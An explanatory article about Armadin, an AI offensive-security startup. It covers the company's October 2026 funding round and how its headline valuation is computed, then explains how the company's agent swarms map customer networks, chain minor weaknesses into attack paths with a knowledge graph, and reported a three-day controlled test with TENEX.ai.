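# Armadin's $2.5 billion valuation: the company, its AI attackers and the case for the price

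## What is Armadin, and what did it announce in October 2026?

Armadin is a US cybersecurity company whose software uses AI agents to attack its customers' computer systems, with their permission, to find the ways in before a real intruder does. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, uses software tools and acts on the results with little or no human direction. On 1 October 2026, less than seven months after its formal launch, Armadin announced that it had raised $255.5 million from investors at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion. The valuation is the price that the deal implies for the whole company.

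Armadin raised the money in a Series B round. Young companies usually sell shares to venture capital funds in stages (a small seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on), and each stage normally sets a new share price. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian fund often written a16z, co-led the round with Accel, a venture firm that had led the Series A. Lead investors negotiate the terms and usually invest the most. According to Help Net Security's *Armadin raises $255.5 million to expand AI offensive security platform* (2026), Bain Capital Ventures and Redpoint joined as new investors, and six other earlier backers returned: 8VC, Ballistic Ventures, Google Ventures, In-Q-Tel, Kleiner Perkins and Menlo Ventures. The round brought Armadin's total funding to $445 million.

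In-Q-Tel, the unusual name on that list, is an independent non-profit that invests in technology US intelligence agencies might use. ABC Money's *AI Security Startup Shatters Records With $190M Raise* (2026) uses the common shorthand for it, the CIA's venture arm. In-Q-Tel's investment suggests official interest in Armadin's product, but does not show that any agency has bought it. Two of the other returning investors have a history with Armadin's chief executive, Kevin Mandia. Google Ventures belongs to the same corporate group as Google, which bought Mandia's previous company, and Mandia worked as an investor at Ballistic Ventures before starting Armadin. Some of the early money therefore came from people who already knew him well, and who may have been better informed than outsiders or easier to persuade.

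Armadin plans to spend the new money on its platform, research, training, and sales and marketing, according to Reuters' *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn after new funding* (2026). It did not publish how much would go to each, but its appointments over the preceding months suggest that it has a product and now needs to sell a lot of it. Its attack platform, Armadin Red, was already on general sale by June, when Armadin (2026) announced a chief operating officer, Barbara Massa, who had run business operations at Mandia's previous company. The announcement listed winning enterprise customers among the immediate priorities. In July Armadin (2026) named a chief revenue officer, Brian Gumbel, who had earlier built up sales at Armis, a security company that ServiceNow later bought for $7.75 billion. A chief financial officer, Frank Verdecanna, followed in September, four weeks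 before the round.

A month after the announcement, *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In October 2026* (Whiting, 2026), a round-up in the trade magazine CRN, repeated the same terms. The list also included a larger security round by Upwind, which protects cloud systems and had raised $400 million at a $3.8 billion valuation. All the figures for Armadin come from Armadin itself, which is normal because private companies have no duty to publish their accounts.

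### The founders and their record

Armadin's four founders are Mandia; Travis Lanham, the chief technology officer; Evan Peña, the chief offensive security officer; and David Slater, the chief architect. Lanham and Slater were security engineers at Google. Peña, who specialises in breaking into organisations at their request, came from Mandiant, Mandia's previous company. David George of Andreessen Horowitz cited the pairing of expert attackers with AI engineers as a reason for investing, along with Mandia's experience of major breaches.

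Mandia was a computer security officer at the Pentagon in the 1990s, as Ping Li, the Accel partner behind the investment, recounts in *Leading Armadin's Series A*. Mandia founded Mandiant in 2004, and it became one of the best-known incident response firms. Organisations call these firms after a break-in to find out how the intruders got in and what they took, and to remove them. FireEye, a maker of security products, bought Mandiant for $1 billion in 2014. *Armadin Secures $189.9 Million in Seed and Series A* (2026) confirms that date; it was published by Cooley, the law firm that advised Mandia throughout Mandiant's life and now advises Armadin. Google bought Mandiant for $5.4 billion in 2022.

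The second sale differed from the first. By 2022 Mandiant was a publicly traded company, because FireEye had sold its own product line and taken the Mandiant name, with Mandia as chief executive. Google's $5.4 billion went to the public shareholders, including Mandia. Short accounts of Armadin tend to confuse the two sales and say that he "sold Mandiant to Google". He did run the business that Google wanted, which is rare experience. But that business earned much of its money by charging for human experts' time, often after an attack, while Armadin has to earn its money from software that finds weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Mandia's contacts and knowledge of how intruders behave carry over to Armadin. It is less certain whether the skill of building a software business does, and for that the Google engineers matter more than Mandia's reputation.

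Armadin formally launched on 10 March 2026, when it reported raising $189.9 million across a seed round and a Series A (Armadin, 2026). It called this the largest such sum in cybersecurity history, but that claim depends on how one defines cybersecurity and "early". ABC Money points to the $200 million Series A rounds that 1Password and OneTrust each raised in 2019, though both were older companies by then.

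Armadin was about a year old when investors valued it at more than $2.5 billion. The launch announcement names the founders but gives no founding date. Mandia said the company started in September 2025 and had since hired more than 60 people, according to Analytics Insight's March article *Mandiant Founder Kevin Mandia Raises $189.9M for Armadin Security Startup*. SecurityWeek reports that Armadin first surfaced quietly in late 2025 with $24 million in seed money, which is consistent with that date. The $24 million must be part of the $189.9 million announced at launch, because the launch money and the Series B already add up to the announced total of $445 million.

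Armadin seems to have moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Palo Alto, some 50 kilometres to the south. It issued its March, June and July 2026 announcements from San Francisco, but its 3 September announcement (Armadin, 2026) from Palo Alto. Whiting also lists Palo Alto, which is the best current answer.

Armadin says it runs attacks "in production" for government bodies and Fortune 500 companies, which are the largest US companies by revenue. "In production" means on the live systems a customer depends on, rather than on a test copy. In the October announcement, Armadin doesn't name any customers or say how many it has. Its description could fit a handful of large organisations trying the product or several dozen paying for it year after year, and the business would be worth far more in the second case.

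### How organisations look for their own weaknesses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an intruder could use. It may be a programming error, such as one that lets a visitor trick a web server into running commands hidden in a request, or a setup mistake, such as leaving the factory password on an administrator's account. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never acquire an exploit, because some are too awkward to use and others give an intruder nothing worth having.

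When a software maker learns of a flaw in its product, it normally discloses the flaw in a published notice and releases a correction, called a patch. Customers then have to install the patch on every affected machine, often after checking that it breaks nothing. Meanwhile, attackers can read the same notice and compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Building an exploit this way used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can now do much of the work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Belgium's Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*, puts the gap between disclosure and exploitation at hours. Mandia, whose company sells a defence against such attacks, also bases his case for it on attackers' speed. "Offense is uniquely advantaged right now," he said in the October announcement, because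 an attacker with AI can find weaknesses and join them together faster than any human team can respond.

Organisations have two traditional ways of finding their vulnerabilities before attackers do. The cheaper is the scanner, a program that contacts each machine on a network, records the software and versions installed, and checks them against a catalogue of known flaws. It can run every night, and it produces a list of flaws, usually with a severity score between 0 and 10 for each. In a large company the list may have many thousands of entries, and the security staff work down it from the top.

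The more expensive option is a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack an organisation's systems with its permission, usually for days or weeks and within limits agreed beforehand, then report what they managed to break into. They go further than a scanner because they exploit the flaws they find. This can show that a seemingly serious vulnerability leads to no further access, or that a seemingly minor one gives access to the whole network.

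A red team has a broader task than penetration testers. It imitates a real attacker to test the organisation's defences as a whole, including its people. It may send deceptive emails to staff, and it tries to stay hidden from the security operations centre, the team and tools that watch the organisation's systems for signs of attack. Much of its purpose is to find out whether the defenders notice, which a penetration test doesn't have to establish. Often only a few managers know about the exercise, because defenders who expect an attack look harder for one.

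### What the list and the yearly test miss

An imaginary insurance company has an old test server that is still reachable from the internet and reveals staff usernames to anyone who sends the right request. Its staff website allows unlimited password guesses. Any ordinary employee account can open a shared folder containing a forgotten script, which includes the password for the backup system. That system holds a copy of every customer record.

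A scanner might score the first flaw as low and the second as medium. It would probably miss the script altogether, because a password in a file is no defect in any catalogued piece of software. Nobody working down a list of thousands would hurry over these entries. Yet together they take a stranger from the public internet to the customer records in four steps. Such a sequence is an attack path, or in Armadin's vocabulary a "kill chain". (Elsewhere in the security business that phrase usually means the general stages of an attack, from first reconnaissance to final theft.)

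This is the gap Armadin has in mind when it complains that scanners score each finding in isolation. Connected findings are hard to spot partly because there are so many combinations to check. A list of 1,000 findings contains about half a million possible pairs and 166 million possible groups of three. Almost all of them are meaningless, and no one can find the few that matter by hand. The scores also overstate some risks. A flaw rated 9.8 may sit on a machine that holds nothing valuable and gives no access to other systems, and the staff will spend their week fixing it and leave the script in its folder.

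Competent human testers would have a good chance of finding the insurer's attack path, because their job is to follow one small weakness to the next. But many organisations commission a penetration test only once a year, and a two-week test covers about 4% of that time. The report describes the network as it was during those two weeks. Afterwards, someone may install a new server, an update may change a setting, or a new manager may receive more access than the job requires. If a weakness appears on a random day, the next yearly test will be about six months away on average. Even during the test, a few people cannot try everything, and once they have found one route to the customer records, they have little reason to look for others.

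Armadin's comparison of six months with a few hours, which makes the yearly test look hopeless, is a little unfair. A well-run company usually learns of a newly disclosed flaw within days, from the maker's notice or a nightly scan, and then has to patch it before attackers exploit it. Attack paths like the insurer's have no disclosure date. They appear and disappear as the company's own network changes, so how often the network changes matters more than how fast somebody can write an exploit. The largest companies, which Armadin wants as customers, also tend to have their own red teams working all year.

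The complaint is still substantial after these corrections. Scanners run every night but don't connect what they find, while human testers do connect their findings but are expensive and soon leave. Armadin offers continuous testing that also connects findings, using a swarm of AI agents that work in parallel on one task and share what they find. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers can repeat the simulated attacks continuously to see whether a software update or a new security control lets an attacker get further into the network or stops the attack earlier. In the insurer's case, the agents might find the script in the same week that someone left it there. Mandia adds that the attacks give defenders practice. He thinks a defence that faces a strong attacker every day should improve in a way it cannot if it faces one only once a year.

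AI has already made finding the path cheap, but fixing vulnerabilities has not become cheaper in the same way, as IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* observes. Somebody still has to change the setting or install the patch, then make sure the claims department can open its files the next morning. A company that already has 10,000 unfixed findings has no obvious need for a machine that produces more.

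Armadin has a decent answer to this. An attack path fails if any one of its necessary links fails, so a customer who can see the whole path can choose the easiest link to break. The insurer could change one password and delete one script in an afternoon, and deal with the username leak and the unlimited guesses later. A short list of proven paths is more useful to a busy team than a long list of possible flaws, but only while it stays short. If the agents find new paths faster than the staff can close them, the customer still has a backlog, although a better-sorted one. Armadin appears to see the problem. In its summer announcements, it calls automatic repair the future of the field and promises that customers will "auto-tune their defenses at compute speed". But Armadin Red, the product it describes there as generally available, is an attack platform.

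## How is a figure like $2.5 billion arrived at?

Investors paid $255.5 million for a minority of Armadin's shares, and the $2.5 billion valuation comes from applying the price of those shares to all the others. A private company's shares may go a year or more without a sale, unlike those of a listed company, which trade all day at prices anyone can look up. A funding round is often the only time a buyer and a seller agree on a price for a private company's shares.

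In a funding round, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors at a negotiated price. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, old and new, gives the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, the price of the company just before the investment. Armadin has not published its share price or share count, but suppose it had 100 million shares before the round and sold new ones at $22.45 each. The old shares would be worth about $2.245 billion. To raise $255.5 million, Armadin would have to issue about 11.4 million new shares, bringing the total to 111.4 million shares worth about $2.5 billion. A different starting count would change the price per share, but the new shares would still make up the same proportion of the total.

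The share count normally includes some shares that nobody owns yet. Young companies pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, and reserve more options for future hires. The usual count includes both. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) gives the example of Square, a payments company that sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Square had 388 million shares on the full count, so newspapers reported a valuation of $6 billion. About 19 million of those shares were options that Square had not yet granted, and they added almost $300 million to the reported valuation.

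### Before or after the money

If Armadin's $2.5 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $255.5 million invested, the new investors received about 10.2% of the company, which was valued at about $2.24 billion before the investment. If the figure is pre-money, the company was valued at nearly $2.76 billion after the investment, and the new investors received about 9.3%. Both percentages are upper limits because Armadin said only that the valuation was "more than" $2.5 billion, and a higher valuation would mean a smaller stake for the same money.

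Neither Armadin's announcement nor the coverage of it, including Reuters and PYMNTS's *Armadin Raises $255 Million to Scale Agentic Cybersecurity Platform* (2026), specifies whether the $2.5 billion is a pre-money or post-money valuation. *Armadin, Inc*, the public profile by the financial data firm Preqin, has a column for post-money valuations but leaves it blank for all three of the company's rounds. Help Net Security writes that the round "brings the company's valuation to" the figure, which faintly suggests a total that includes the new money. Post-money is also the measure that venture investors mostly use.

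That convention is not dependable, however. In May 2026 Armada, an unrelated computing company, raised $230 million at a price that Chowdhry, in *Armada*, gives as $2 billion pre-money. Armada's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2026), announced the same deal as "a $2 billion valuation" without specifying pre-money or post-money. A reader who took their figure as post-money would put the new investors' stake at 11.5%, when it was 10.3%. Other companies' figures are labeled. StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, reported that the weapons maker Anduril had raised $5 billion at $61 billion post-money. Armadin's figure is more likely to be post-money, and if it is not, the valuation would shift by only about a tenth.

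### What the investors bought

A larger problem is that the multiplication puts the same price on every share. Founders and employees of a venture-backed company hold common shares, while its investors normally receive convertible preferred shares. When the company is sold, preferred shareholders can either convert to common shares and take their percentage of the sale price, or keep their preferred shares and claim a liquidation preference, a fixed sum they receive before common shareholders get anything. The standard preference, known as 1X, equals the amount they invested.

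If an investor puts in *I* at a post-money valuation of *P*, and the company is later sold for *X*, an investor with a 1X preference and first claim on the proceeds receives either (*I*/*P*) × *X* or *I*, whichever is larger. If the sale brings in less than *I*, the investor receives all of *X*.

Armadin has not made its terms public, so this example assumes that the October investors have the standard preference. If another company bought Armadin for $1 billion, they could convert their shares and receive 10.2% of the price, or about $102 million, or they could claim the preference and get back their full $255.5 million. They would claim the preference, leaving $744.5 million for everyone else. If the earlier investors converted, each of the imaginary 100 million old shares would bring in $7.45, compared with $22.45 for each new share. An employee who had valued their stake at the October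 price would therefore receive about a third of what they expected.

The gap between what preferred and common shares pay closes as the sale price rises. Above $2.5 billion, the October investors do better by converting to common shares, and every share then pays the same. The gap is widest in a very poor sale. If every investor since the seed round holds a 1X preference, a sale at or below the $445 million raised so far would leave the founders and staff with nothing for their common shares.

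In an initial public offering (IPO), by contrast, when a company first lists its shares on a stock exchange, preferred shares usually convert to common automatically, even if that leaves their owners worse off. Investors can negotiate protection against this. Investors in Square, for example, had secured a promise of at least $18.56 a share in an IPO, 20% more than they paid. When Square listed at $9 a share in November 2015, it had to give them $93 million worth of additional shares, which reduced the other owners' stakes.

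### How far headline valuations overshoot

Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the size of this effect across 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out the rights of each class of share. A US company must refile its certificate whenever it authorises a new class. Lawyers and law students read the certificates and coded the terms, because commercial databases left out some of the most valuable terms.

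Their model works backwards from the price of the round. It assumes the newest investors paid a fair price for the particular rights they received, then finds the value of the whole company that would make those rights worth that much. To do this, it runs through the company's possible futures, in which the value swings widely (with a volatility of 90% a year) and a sale, listing or failure comes after four years on average. In each future, every class of shareholder takes whatever its contract allows. The fair value of the company is the one at which the newest investors' average payoff, discounted to the present, equals their investment.

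In the final version, Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value and that common shares were 56% overvalued. Fourteen companies had headline valuations more than double their fair value, and 65 of the 135 had fair values below $1 billion, so they no longer qualified as unicorns. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published this version in January 2020, according to Poets&Quants (2020), a business-school news site. A few extreme companies pull the average up. In the 2017 draft, the average overvaluation was 50% but the median was 37%. Square was one of the extremes. Using their model, Gornall and Strebulaev valued it at $2.2 billion when the press reported $6 billion. A year later, it opened on the stock market at about $2.7 billion.

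One of their worked examples resembles Armadin's round. A company sells 10% of itself for $100 million, for a post-money valuation of $1 billion, with a plain 1X preference and an unissued option pool of 5%. Its fair value comes out at $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. The example then varies the newest investors' terms one at a time. The last column of the table below scales the results to $2.5 billion.

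| Newest investors' terms | Headline above fair value | Fair value behind a $2.5 billion headline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1X preference | 30% | $1.9 billion |
| 1X, paid before all other investors | 36% | $1.8 billion |
| 1X, plus money back in an IPO | 56% | $1.6 billion |
| 2X preference | 94% | $1.3 billion |

Armadin probably belongs near the top of this table. The harsher terms were uncommon even among the unicorns. Only eight of the 135 gave their newest investors a preference above 1X, and about 15% guaranteed a return in an IPO. A company that investors are eager to back has little reason to offer such terms. Uber, which gave its latest investors few extra rights, had a headline valuation only 12% too high. Generous terms were more common at companies in trouble. Among the 44 companies in the sample that had since listed, sold themselves or closed, the worst-performing fifth had been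 overvalued by 79% on average and the best-performing fifth by 43%. In 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back in a sale and reported a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round. By the model's estimate, its real value had fallen by 67%.

All these percentages depend on the model's assumptions. When the researchers changed those one by one, the median overvaluation ranged from 23% to 48%. The lowest figure came from assuming that companies always choose between a sale and an IPO in the way that suits common shareholders, which the researchers call unrealistic. It therefore seems safe to say that unicorns are overvalued, but the size of the overvaluation is much less certain, particularly for a company like Armadin. The average unicorn in the sample had raised seven rounds over several years and had eight classes of share, while Armadin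 is about a year old and has raised three rounds.

The model also cannot show whether the newest investors overpaid, because it assumes their price was fair. A fair value of $1.9 billion for Armadin would mean only that its shares of all classes are together worth that much if Andreessen Horowitz and Accel judged its prospects correctly. If they were too hopeful, the company is worth less than $1.9 billion.

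The finding has met little resistance from venture capitalists. Gornall and Strebulaev cite a survey in which 91% of them said that unicorns were overvalued. Vasconcelos and Strebulaev (2022) repeated the 48% figure in an article for lawyers, but this isn't independent support, since Strebulaev worked on the original study. The nearest thing to a defence from Armadin's backers predates the study. In *When Is a "Mark" Not a Mark?*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Kupor (2016) said that valuing private companies is "more of an art than a science", because their shares don't trade continuously, and that funds ultimately give their investors cash or stock, whatever their estimates were along the way. This defence has some merit, because liquidation preferences change who gets what only when a company disappoints, and Gornall and Strebulaev accept that investors had rarely needed them. An investor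 who expects Armadin to sell for $10 billion can reasonably ignore the question of overvaluation, but its employees have more reason to care because their common shares have no protection.

### Armadin's price since December 2025

The first reported valuation of Armadin appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025. Citing unnamed sources, the newspaper said the company was in talks to raise at least $100 million at a valuation of $600 million or more. An item in the newsletter Ben's Bites, *Armadin, launched by Mandiant's founder Kevin Mandia to fight AI hacking*, preserves the headline and credits the newspaper.

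The next round closed by March 2026, and Armadin announced the amount raised but not the valuation. Cooley gave no valuation either, and the market commentary site AllMind noted that the company had not disclosed one. The deal had grown since December. Signalbase's *Armadin Security Raises $165M Series A* puts the Series A at $165 million excluding the seed money, which is consistent with the total announced at launch.

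The apparent rise in Armadin's value from $600 million to $2.5 billion, about fourfold in ten months, partly reflects the investors' own cash, since each dollar invested adds a dollar to a post-money valuation. The change in share price is a better guide, and dividing the value just before the October round by the value just after the March round gives a rough estimate of it. If the March investors paid the price under discussion in December, a share cost roughly three to four times as much by October. The range is wide because either valuation could be pre-money or post-money.

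The investors who bought the $165 million of shares may well have paid a higher price than the $600 million valuation implies. That figure came from unfinished talks, and the company then raised much more than the $100 million mentioned alongside it. Selling $165 million of shares at a post-money valuation of $600 million would have given the new investors 27.5% of the company, so the existing owners had good reason to hold out for a higher price. If the post-money valuation was $1 billion, the share price would have slightly more than doubled by October, which is still very fast but a smaller rise than the headlines suggest.

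Accel was a lead investor in both rounds, so in October it had reason to want a low price as a buyer and a high one as an existing shareholder. Venture funds commonly revalue their older shares at the price of the latest round, so a high October price also raised the paper value of the shares Accel had bought in March. Andreessen Horowitz did not invest in March, so it had no earlier stake to revalue and good reason to want a low price.

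## How do Armadin's agents find a way into a network?

Armadin's agents map a customer's exposed systems, attack many of them at once, and link the successful attacks into paths. The customer then gets a record of each path and advice on how to close it. Armadin has described this process in press releases and interviews. Most other details come from its investors and from two larger security companies that offer its tests to their own customers. All of these sources gain if the product sells. They agree on the main stages but leave out much of the engineering.

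Armadin's partnerships with two larger companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, both date from 30 April 2026 and cover different parts of the attack. Palo Alto Networks offers the external part, which targets everything a stranger on the internet can reach. CrowdStrike offers the internal part, which tests how far an intruder could get once inside. MSSP Alert's *Armadin Expands AI Attack Validation Push* lists the internal targets as networks, infrastructure, endpoints (laptops, servers and similar devices) and the identity systems that decide who may log in to what. CrowdStrike's customers get Armadin Red, the attack platform itself, according to Armadin (2026).

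### Mapping what is exposed

The external attack begins with passive discovery, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Expands Frontier AI Defense with Armadin Partnership* (2026). This normally means gathering information without probing the target's machines, such as by checking public registers to see which internet addresses and website names belong to an organisation. The platform also looks for exposed cloud systems and for "secrets", which are passwords and access keys left in the open, perhaps in published code. The agents then begin active reconnaissance, in which they contact the machines they have found and work out from the replies which services each one runs. Services are programs that wait for requests, such as web servers and mail servers.

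Mapping comes first because large organisations rarely have a complete list of what they own. The imaginary insurer described earlier could not fix its old test server if nobody remembered it existed. Travis Lanham, Armadin's chief technology officer, said in *From 1% Coverage to Continuous Security Testing* (2026), a podcast episode by Armadin investor Kleiner Perkins, that a human-led assessment might cover 1% of an organisation's attack surface, meaning all the points where an intruder could try to get in. He claimed that Armadin can cover all of it without charging $100 million. That figure seems to assume that experts charge $1 million to test 1%, so testing everything would cost a hundred times as much.

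Lanham's comparison undervalues human testers. They look first where experience suggests a weakness is likely, so their 1% may contain far more than 1% of the serious problems. The claim of full coverage is also difficult to check, because that would require a complete list of the customer's systems, including forgotten ones, and the mapping is meant to produce that list. A customer could partly test the claim by not telling Armadin about some systems it knows of and counting how many of them the agents find.

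### Why Armadin uses a graph

Armadin stores what it finds in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Each point, or node, might be a machine, an account or a password. Each link, or edge, is a relation, such as "this account can log in to that machine". Li describes Armadin's graph as a map of the customer's entire attack surface, updated in real time. He expects it to show customers whether they are secure right now, which a yearly report cannot do.

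A plain list can hold the same facts but loses the connections between them. ZIRAN's *Knowledge Graph*, the documentation of an open-source security tool, gives an example in which a scan finds one tool that can read files and another that can send requests over the web. A graph shows that the first can feed the second, so an intruder could use them together to copy files out of the organisation.

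An attack graph is a graph of an intruder's possible moves. CloudSEK's *What are Attack Graphs?* (2026), an explainer by a security vendor, describes the nodes as systems, conditions or vulnerabilities, and the edges as the actions that take an attacker from one to the next. In the insurer's graph, the leaked usernames and the unlimited password guesses would together lead to an employee's account, and further edges would lead from there to the customer records. A program finds the attack path by starting at the node for a stranger on the internet and following the edges until it reaches the records.

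Following edges greatly reduces the search. As calculated earlier, 1,000 findings contain about 166 million possible groups of three. If each finding in the graph leads to three others on average, there are only 1,000 × 3 × 3 = 9,000 chains of three to examine. If an outsider can reach only 50 of the findings directly, just 50 × 3 × 3 = 450 of those chains start from the internet. Real attack paths can be longer, and each extra step in this example triples the number of chains, but a computer can easily handle numbers of that size.

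The graph can also serve as the swarm's shared memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than the full record of a large network. With a graph, one agent can store a password it has found, and another can look it up days later when it reaches a login page. ZIRAN's documentation makes the same point about its own scans, in which a tool found in the first phase may become dangerous only when combined with a permission found in the fourth. Lanham said on the podcast that an agent, unlike a human, can know everything that has happened in an environment. The database comes closer to that than any single agent, which still has to retrieve the right part of the record.

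Graphs of this kind are older than Armadin. SpecterOps, another security company, makes BloodHound, a well-known program that maps how an intruder could move between accounts and machines. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) announced that BloodHound's commercial version would also cover Amazon's cloud and the accounts that organisations give to AI agents. Like Armadin, SpecterOps argues that attackers experience a network as one connected system and that defenders need to see it that way too. Li calls Armadin's graph an industry-first "system of record", but the product is probably set apart by how its agents build and use the graph. BloodHound works mainly from data that the customer's own staff collect, while Armadin's agents have to discover much of the map themselves and then attack along the routes they find.

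### How three small weaknesses make one serious path

Suppose a hospital group has a public website for booking appointments. When a visitor makes a mistake on a form, the error message includes the name of an internal server. The part of the site that fetches pictures also passes visitors' requests to machines inside the hospital's network. The internal server produces reports on patients and requires no password, because its designers assumed only staff could reach it.

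Together, the three weaknesses let anyone on the internet read patient reports, though each looks minor by itself. The server's name is useless to somebody who cannot connect to the server. The picture feature offers a way in, but a stranger would not know what to ask for. The missing password does no harm while outsiders cannot reach the machine. Each weakness scored low because of an obstacle that one of the others removed.

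A scanner might record the revealing error message from outside the network and the missing login from inside it, but as two unconnected entries. It would be less likely to detect the picture feature, which the hospital's own programmers wrote. Some website scanners test for this sort of behaviour, but a scanner that found it would still have to follow the request to its destination to show that it led to patient reports.

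Human testers often find such cases. Praetorian, a security testing firm, describes a client with three vulnerabilities, none rated above medium, that together formed a high-risk path. Under a typical repair policy, the client's staff would have 60 days to fix a medium-severity flaw and 90 days to fix a low one, or would fix it when they had time. Following the scores would therefore leave the path open for about two months. Praetorian advises breaking at least one step as soon as possible. *Chaining Low/Info Level Vulnerabilities for Pwnage*, a tester's article published by LevelBlue, also notes that low-severity findings end up at the bottom of reports.

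### Sending out the swarm

Once they have a map, Armadin's agents attack in parallel. They can draw on more than 50,000 templates, according to Palo Alto Networks, which doesn't define the word. In security testing, a template is usually a prepared check for one weakness, containing the request to send and the reply that would confirm the problem. Many ordinary scanners use templates like this. Some of the swarm's range therefore probably comes from conventional automation, while the language models choose which checks to run, devise attacks where no template fits, and connect the results. Lanham's remark at the March launch that the attacker "doesn't just follow a script" is consistent with this.

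At launch, Armadin described the agents as specialised and said they used custom models. Mandia has since listed what the platform is meant to attack, including websites, networks, identity systems, cloud services and other companies' AI agents. Armadin has not explained how it divides the work among its agents, though it would make sense to give each area its own kind. Nor has it said whether "custom" means models it trained from scratch or existing models it trained further, which is much cheaper and more common.

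Evan Peña, the chief offensive security officer, said at launch that Armadin was taking decades of red-team expertise and "reinforcing it into AI models". There are two usual ways to do this. A developer can train a model on records of experts' past attacks, so that it learns to predict their next step. A developer can also let the model attempt attacks on practice networks and strengthen whatever behaviour led to success, which is called reinforcement learning. Hacking suits this second method because a computer can often check whether an attack worked. Peña's word "reinforcing" suggests reinforcement learning, but he may have been speaking loosely, and Armadin could well use both methods.

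A model that only imitates experts tends to repeat attacks they already knew. Learning by trial and error may help it discover new ones, though it may also learn habits that work only on the practice networks. Peña added that the models were "outpacing our human operators at every turn", but gave no measurements. A machine can easily try more things per hour than a person without being better at finding the one weakness that an experienced tester would find.

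Kleiner Perkins, an Armadin investor, writes in *Armadin* (2026) that the platform "learns from each attempt" and crafts increasingly effective attacks. This could simply mean that when a defence blocks one approach, an agent records it and the next agent tries another. It could also mean that Armadin uses the results of its attacks to train its models further, so that every customer benefits from what the swarm has learned elsewhere. Further training could make the system improve faster and would make it harder for competitors to copy, but a bank might object to Armadin training its models on details of the bank's weaknesses. Armadin has not made clear which method it uses.

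### Proving a path and reporting it

Each step in an attack graph is a prediction until it has been tested. The graph may show that an account can log in to a server when a firewall blocks the connection or someone has since changed the password. Longer paths are less likely to work. If each step has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, a three-step path works about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) and a six-step path about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). A customer that received untested paths would waste much of its effort on routes that no intruder could use.

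Armadin's agents test a possible path into a network by trying it. According to the October announcement, reported by Help Net Security, the proven paths start with "unauthenticated remote code execution", which means making a machine run the attacker's commands without logging in. They continue through "lateral movement", which means moving from that machine to others, and end in a complete takeover of the customer's cloud systems. An intruder with that much control can usually read, change or delete nearly anything the organisation keeps in the cloud.

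It is less clear how much of a path the agents actually carry out. Palo Alto Networks says that once the swarm has got in, it "simulates post-exploitation behavior", meaning what an intruder does after the first break-in. The agents might perform each step in a harmless form, for instance by copying a marker file instead of patient records, or they might perform only the break-in and calculate the rest from the graph. Performing every step would be much stronger proof that the path works. The platform logs every attack chain as evidence, which suggests that the agents actually perform at least some of the steps, but a log could also contain calculated ones.

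Peña said on the podcast that customers want a prioritised list instead of a hundred separate findings, ranked by how exploitable each risk is and how badly it would affect the business. According to Help Net Security, customers also see the "blast radius" of each path, meaning how much an intruder could reach or damage from it. Agents can find out whether a risk is exploitable by trying the attack, but they will find it harder to judge the effect on the business. That depends on facts that may not be on the network, such as which factory would stop if a certain server failed, so the customer's staff will probably have to correct that part of the ranking.

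Kleiner Perkins writes that Armadin's elite red team of human testers oversees the work to keep it precise and safe. A few experts could review a short list of attack paths before the customer sees it, but they could not follow every action of a large swarm of agents. Armadin has not published how many people it assigns to each customer. More experts would make the service more expensive to run, and the number also affects its quality.

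The customer or another company then has to make the repairs. In the CrowdStrike partnership, CrowdStrike's experts and partners decide what to fix first and carry out the work. MindFort, a competitor that sells automated testing from $499 a month, compared its product with Armadin's using Armadin's public pages from July to October 2026. It concluded that Armadin's product gives guidance on repairs but, unlike MindFort's, does not write the corrected code. MindFort found no public statement on many other points, including whether Armadin tests source code or repeats an attack to check that a repair worked. A competitor has reason to make such a list long, and this one may be too long, because SiliconANGLE's account of repeatable attacks implies that customers can run the test again.

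### The three-day test with TENEX.ai

Armadin's most detailed public example is a three-day controlled attack on what it calls "a leading global institution". TENEX.ai, which runs security operations centres for customers using AI agents and human analysts, defended the institution. The two companies described the exercise on 3 August 2026 in *Armadin and TENEX.ai Run the Largest Controlled Live AI Cyberattack on Record*, a press release that Armadin prepared. The claim to a record can't be checked, because the release cites no record-keeper and no earlier attack for comparison.

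The conditions, as the release describes them, were demanding. The institution gave the swarm no source code and no privileged logins, such as an administrator's. It also didn't exempt the swarm from its defences, as organisations sometimes do to save testers' time. Those defences included a web application firewall, security software on its computers and a security operations centre. The agents attacked the institution's external systems, web applications and internal network. The release doesn't specify whether they broke into the internal network from outside or started there by agreement, and breaking in would be a much greater achievement.

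The swarm first gathered data about the institution and put it into a knowledge graph. It then launched 1,300 attacks with 26,000 agents, which took 17 million actions against more than 25,000 services. The attacks produced 38 validated attack paths and 238 findings, 98 of which Armadin calls "significant". The institution's security tools raised 101,169 alerts. TENEX.ai examined all of them and traced the attack through 231 billion recorded events.

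Some simple division makes these totals easier to judge.

| Published totals | Average |
|---|---|
| 26,000 agents in 1,300 attacks | 20 agents per attack |
| 17 million actions by 26,000 agents | about 650 actions per agent |
| 17 million actions against 25,000 services | about 680 actions per service |
| 1,300 attacks, 38 validated paths | about 34 attacks per path |
| 17 million actions, 38 validated paths | about 450,000 actions per path |
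| 17 million actions, 101,169 alerts | about 170 actions per alert |

The totals are at least consistent. According to TENEX.ai, one recorded event in every 13,338 came from the attacker. Dividing the 231 billion events by 13,338 gives 17.3 million, close to the number of actions that Armadin reports. Either most actions left one event in the institution's records, or some left several and others none.

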